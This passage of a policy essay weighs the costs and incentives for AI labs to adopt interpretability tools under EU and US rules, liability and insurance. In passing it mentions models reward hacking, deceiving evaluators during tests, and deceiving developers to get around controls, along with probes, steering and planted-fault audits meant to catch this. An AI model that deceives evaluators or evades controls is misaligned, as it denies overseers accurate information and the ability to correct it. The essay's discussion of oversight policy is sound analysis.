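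For a fault in a finished model, however, the alternative to diagnosis is usually a round of fine-tuning rather than several days of the main training run. A more realistic saving is then the $50,000 per correction assumed earlier, which can't pay for many weeks of investigation. Diagnosis makes the most financial sense early in a large training run or when the same fault keeps coming back.

### Lasting adoption or a response to a bad summer

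Some of the demand came from the incidents. OpenAI held talks with Goodfire while trying to explain its breaches, and Goodfire introduced its probes for reward hacking in September with an account of the attack on Hugging Face. Similarly, Intel's managers became much more interested in proof after the Pentium error.

But the change began before the first disclosures. Google DeepMind's team announced its turn towards practical problems seven months earlier, in December 2025. Anthropic used natural language autoencoders to examine Opus 4.6 before releasing it, and Lindsey says the team changed direction over the past year. Models' reasoning is also becoming less readable, which gives labs a reason to use interpretability even after the public has forgotten the incidents.

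Monitoring with probes and small teams that investigate serious faults therefore look likely to last. But Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both given lower priority to the expensive, long-term attempt to understand whole models, so more practical use doesn't necessarily mean a larger upfront investment. Labs also have less financial reason to keep funding investigations than Intel had to keep funding proof. Intel kept using proof because it replaced most of the testing in one part of the processor, while Anthropic's investigators work alongside transcript searches, reruns and reviews of training environments, which the company still has to pay for.

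## What laws, buyers and insurers reward

Airbus could drop some mandatory tests because the authorities accepted proof in their place. No law in force in the EU or the United States appears to excuse AI developers from a test if they examine a model's internals, or to require them to do so. The closest provision is in a European code of practice, under which developers should give evaluators access to activations where appropriate.

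### Europe's code of practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, because a failure in one could cause harm across the European market. Article 55 requires these developers to evaluate their models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft, but it doesn't mention interpretability.

Developers can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by following a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote its chapter on safety and security. The drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would face the chapter's duties, according to a statement on ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu. According to the site's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the European Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and models released before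 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The code lists example methods for evaluating a model, such as benchmarks and simulated attacks, and for making it safer, such as fine-tuning it to refuse certain requests. Neither list includes interpretability, though the code treats a lack of explainability as a possible source of risk. It also requires developers to give internal and external evaluators adequate access to the model. This includes access to activations and gradients, which show how small internal changes would affect the output, but only "as appropriate", a phrase that a developer could read narrowly.

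Another provision, which may matter more, requires evaluators to use at least state-of-the-art techniques to minimise the risk that a model deceives them during a test. Anthropic used one such technique when it steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 to be less aware that it was being tested. The code defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, which goes beyond best practice. If steering becomes an established way to expose deception, companies that follow the code may have to use it, or something as good, even if the code isn't amended.

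The code gives little credit for better methods. Under it, a company that achieves equal or better safety more efficiently by other means deserves recognition for advancing the field, but can't drop a test in return. Developers can skip outside evaluation of a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The new model must score at most negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks and have no known differences likely to make it materially riskier. Evidence from a model's internals could help show that the second condition is met, but it can't replace the benchmarks. A lab's next flagship will rarely qualify because it is usually more capable than the last.

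### American laws and bills

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and penalises those that don't follow it. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it said the requirements would formalise what it and many other leading companies already did. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties and takes effect in January 2027. Illinois lawmakers have passed a comparable measure, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

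The California and New York laws let developers choose their safety methods. A lab risks a fine for failing to examine each model's internals only if it promised to do so in its framework. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state proposals have failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice have become law. Interpretability may therefore have to become routine at several labs before a state requires it.

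A federal executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. Also in June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't tell whether evidence from a model's internals would count in a developer's favour.

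The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill, is more detailed. Its strictest rules would cover developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to hire a licensed auditor to report at least every six months on whether its safeguards were adequate. Auditors would choose their own methods, subject to government approval, and could lose their licences if technical change made those methods obsolete. They could demand access to systems and any other information they reasonably needed. The auditing rules don't mention access to a model's activations, but an auditor could argue that it needs it.

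The bill would also require developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A lab may need to read the model's activations to tell deception from a mistake. But the 72 hours start when the lab learns enough to believe an incident has occurred, so a lab that doesn't check for deception has less to report.

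A good diagnosis could be worth far more if the government suspended a model. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could issue a provisional order of up to 45 days against a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The order would have to state the conditions for lifting it. If the model earned $10 million a day in profit, a diagnosis that helped end the suspension ten days early would be worth $100 million.

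The bill went to two House committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). By mid-September, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Semafor reported that month that a Senate bill still being prepared was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. Bills that don't pass before this Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced.

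Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which leaked in October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, calls it a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) reports that evaluators would not need a licence under the draft, which would remove the FRONTIER Act's main way of making them update their methods. Anthropic said it would rewrite the part that overrides state laws.

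Other bills also set duties without specifying a technique. One from September 2025 would require federal testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Another would require developers to be able to shut their models down, which they can do without understanding how the models work.

### What the labs have promised

Anthropic reported in an October 2026 update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap that interpretability had become an important part of how it assesses alignment. All the company's recent system cards include evidence from interpretability. But in the same update, Anthropic retired the alignment goal under which it had reported this progress, while it considers which goals would be more effective. None of the roadmap's remaining dated goals is specifically about interpretability.

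OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) introduced safety cases, which are arguments, supported by evidence, that a model is safe enough. A safety case can combine behavioural tests, monitoring and evidence from activations. Interpretability can supply the evidence from activations, but a lab can also make a safety case without it.

The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework proposed monitoring a model's written reasoning as an early defence against deception. It didn't settle on safeguards for models that could reason harmfully in ways a monitor couldn't follow, because those still needed research. The lack of such safeguards matters more as models write out less of their reasoning.

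### Will customers pay for explanations?

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that many companies avoid AI in high-stakes financial and safety-critical work because nobody can set firm limits on its mistakes. The law requires mortgage lenders to explain their decisions, so they may be unable to use a model that nobody can explain. Amodei said Anthropic would try to win customers in such industries, and he urged competitors who didn't like that to invest in interpretability too.

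Such sales would lower the break-even point. In the earlier example with b at $30,000, the lab needs 50 corrections to recover $3 million. If the tools also attract customers who bring in $1.2 million of extra profit, the lab has $1.8 million left to recover and needs 30 corrections.

Lenders can satisfy the law without explaining a language model. US lenders must give rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision, and a small scoring model can supply them exactly. Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) that simple models often perform about as well as complex ones on the kind of structured data lenders use. A lender could use a simple model to make the decision and a language model to handle the correspondence. Natural language autoencoders can invent details, so their descriptions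 would be a poor basis for explaining why someone was refused a mortgage.

Customers may also buy interpretability for other reasons. Rakuten, for example, bought it to find personal data cheaply. Amodei's argument seems stronger for work that needs a language model's full ability, such as reviewing complex medical records, where there may be no simple substitute.

Government contracts could also create demand for interpretability tools, but suppliers can meet the disclosure terms of a July 2025 US order on political bias in federal AI without them. Suppliers can show openness about ideological judgments by disclosing system prompts, specifications or test results. Under the order, agencies should avoid asking for weights or other sensitive technical data where practicable.

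### Liability and insurance

A lab has more reason to prevent harm caused by its model if a court can make it pay for that harm. In August 2025, the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o was defectively designed. In such a case, a court may consider whether a safer design was feasible. The plaintiffs might then try to show that the lab could have found and corrected a dangerous tendency, and the lab might defend itself by showing that it had investigated the model thoroughly.

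The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for an injured person to prove that a product was defective or caused the harm, they need only show that this is likely. The court must then presume it, although the company can try to prove otherwise. A developer that understands its model's behaviour may be better able to do so.

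Insurers could reward interpretability with lower premiums, but they have focused more on limiting what they cover. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An exclusion leaves the loss with the company that uses the AI. That company may then demand that its supplier provide better evidence of safety or promise to cover such losses.

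No insurer appears to have advertised a discount for examining a model's internals. To price one, an insurer would need to know how much interpretability reduces claims, and there are few claims to learn from. A 10% discount on a $2 million premium would save a lab only $200,000 a year. If the tools cost $3 million, one year's saving would reduce the number of corrections needed to break even from 50 to 47.

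### Five ways to change the calculation

Governments could require a particular method, give credit for it, make labs pay for harm, fund shared tools or require labs to give auditors access. The table applies each policy to the earlier example, where tools costing $3 million save $30,000 per correction. In one column, each correction also prevents $30,000 of extra losses for the lab and $240,000 for outsiders, while in the other it prevents no extra harm.

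The table is based on the assumptions that credit removes $600,000 worth of required tests, liability makes the lab pay for half of the harm to outsiders, and public money covers half the cost of the tools. Another assumption is that $1 million of the $3 million is for software the lab would have to build anyway if auditors had a right to read activations.

| Policy | Effect on the lab's calculation | Corrections needed if the tools prevent extra harm | Corrections needed if they don't |
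|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 50 | 100 |
| Mandate for a named method | The lab must pay the $3 million | No choice | No choice |
| Credit towards required tests | Upfront cost falls to $2.4 million | 40 | 80 |
| Liability for outcomes | Each useful correction saves another $120,000 | 17 | 100 |
| Public funding | Upfront cost falls to $1.5 million | 25 | 50 |
| Access for auditors | $2 million of the upfront cost remains | 34 | 67 |

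Of the five, only liability rewards tools solely for preventing harm. The other four also make useless tools cheaper or compulsory, so they need a separate check that the tools work.

### Requiring a method or giving credit for it

A mandate can force labs to pay for interpretability even when most of the benefit goes to other people. It can also keep them using the wrong technology. If a law had required sparse autoencoders in 2024, Google DeepMind might have had to keep building them after losing confidence in them. Amodei, who wants more interpretability research, opposed a mandate in 2025 because it wasn't clear what a law should require companies to do.

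The measurement problem remains. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which criticizes OpenAI's proposals for federal regulation, points out that most of the measurement methods and assessors the proposed system depends on don't exist yet.

Supporters of a mandate could reply that it can be narrow and easy to revise, like Microsoft's compulsory checks for device drivers. A similar rule for AI might require labs to monitor for a few dangerous uses, with a stated error rate, and let them choose between probes and other monitors. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the FRONTIER Act for licensing evaluators instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. This avoids fixing one method in law, but a lab could also comply without using interpretability.

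Credit gives labs a choice and rewards them for replacing work they would otherwise have to do. But it could also reward paperwork. A lab could hand over thousands of labelled features that no regulator has time to check, then drop a test that would have found a real fault.

Regulators could grant credit for an interpretability tool only after it passes a test. Investigators would use the tool on a set of models, some with deliberately planted faults, and would have to find enough of the faults without too many false alarms. Amodei describes a similar exercise at Anthropic, in which one team introduced a fault and several others found it, some with help from interpretability. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, so regulators would need to keep changing the test and retain some behavioural tests as a check.

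Credit is also valuable to a lab only if it replaces expensive requirements. Under the EU code, evaluators should have at least 20 business days to assess most systemic risks. If credit let a lab release a model a week earlier, and the model earned $1 million a day in profit, the lab would gain $7 million, more than twice the cost of the tools in the example. The lab would gain nothing from finishing the evaluations sooner if other work needed for the release ran at the same time and took just as long.

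### Making labs pay without discouraging them from looking

Liability lets each lab decide how to prevent harm, but it can make knowing about a problem legally risky. Suppose a probe indicates that a model has become manipulative, and managers release the model anyway. If the model then harms someone, the probe's result becomes evidence that the company knew about the problem. Lawyers may therefore advise a lab not to run the probe, or not to keep its results.

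The new European rules partly answer this objection. If a court can presume a defect because the model is too complex for the injured person to explain, ignorance no longer protects the developer. Lawmakers could also reduce penalties for companies that investigate promptly and disclose what they find, while still making them compensate anyone harmed. The FRONTIER Act would instead protect licensed auditors from most lawsuits. That might encourage more firms to become auditors, but it wouldn't make developers more willing to investigate their own models.

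A lab also can't pay damages that exceed its assets, so the threat of a lawsuit does less to deter it from taking the worst risks. Governments need rules for those risks that apply before a model is released.

### Sharing tools and opening models

Public funding could support work that no single lab would pay for because competitors could copy it. In *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security*, Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025) propose funding for shared infrastructure, a standards group at the US standards agency NIST, and publicly funded computing for interpretability research. Their main example is the National Deep Inference Fabric, a system that lets researchers run their own code inside a model while the provider keeps control of the weights.

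People from Goodfire and Transluce, a non-profit that audits AI models, helped write the proposal, so their organisations could benefit from the money. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 took up part of the idea by recommending an interpretability research programme led by the defence research agency DARPA.

Public money may replace what labs would have spent anyway. It may also pay for tools that work well on open models but not on the leading closed ones. The best response to these risks is to fund things that many labs can reuse, such as labelled conversations, collections of models with planted faults, and software for reading activations. Labs that gain nothing from using such tools still won't want them, even at a lower price.

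Access for auditors could create some of that demand. A lab that builds software to let outsiders read activations can also use it for its own probes and investigations. The lab also has a reason to look for faults before the audit, because an auditor might otherwise find them first.

Developers worry about security because each additional person with deep access could leak trade secrets or help someone steal a model. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that some in the industry have criticised the "aggressive auditing regime" in an earlier draft of the House bill. But auditors can run approved experiments on the lab's own machines and take away only the results, not the weights. The FRONTIER Act would let developers impose reasonable security rules on auditors, and the EU code also calls for suitable protection when evaluators get deeper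 access.

Access can still become a formality if auditors lack the time, money or expertise to use it. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls on governments and industry to ensure independent evaluators have funding and sufficient access. The company has promised a more detailed proposal by 15 December 2026 on who should pay evaluators, what they should be able to see and how to protect their independence. If the proposal includes a right to read activations, it will go further than the auditing rules in the FRONTIER Act, under which auditors have to argue that they need this access.
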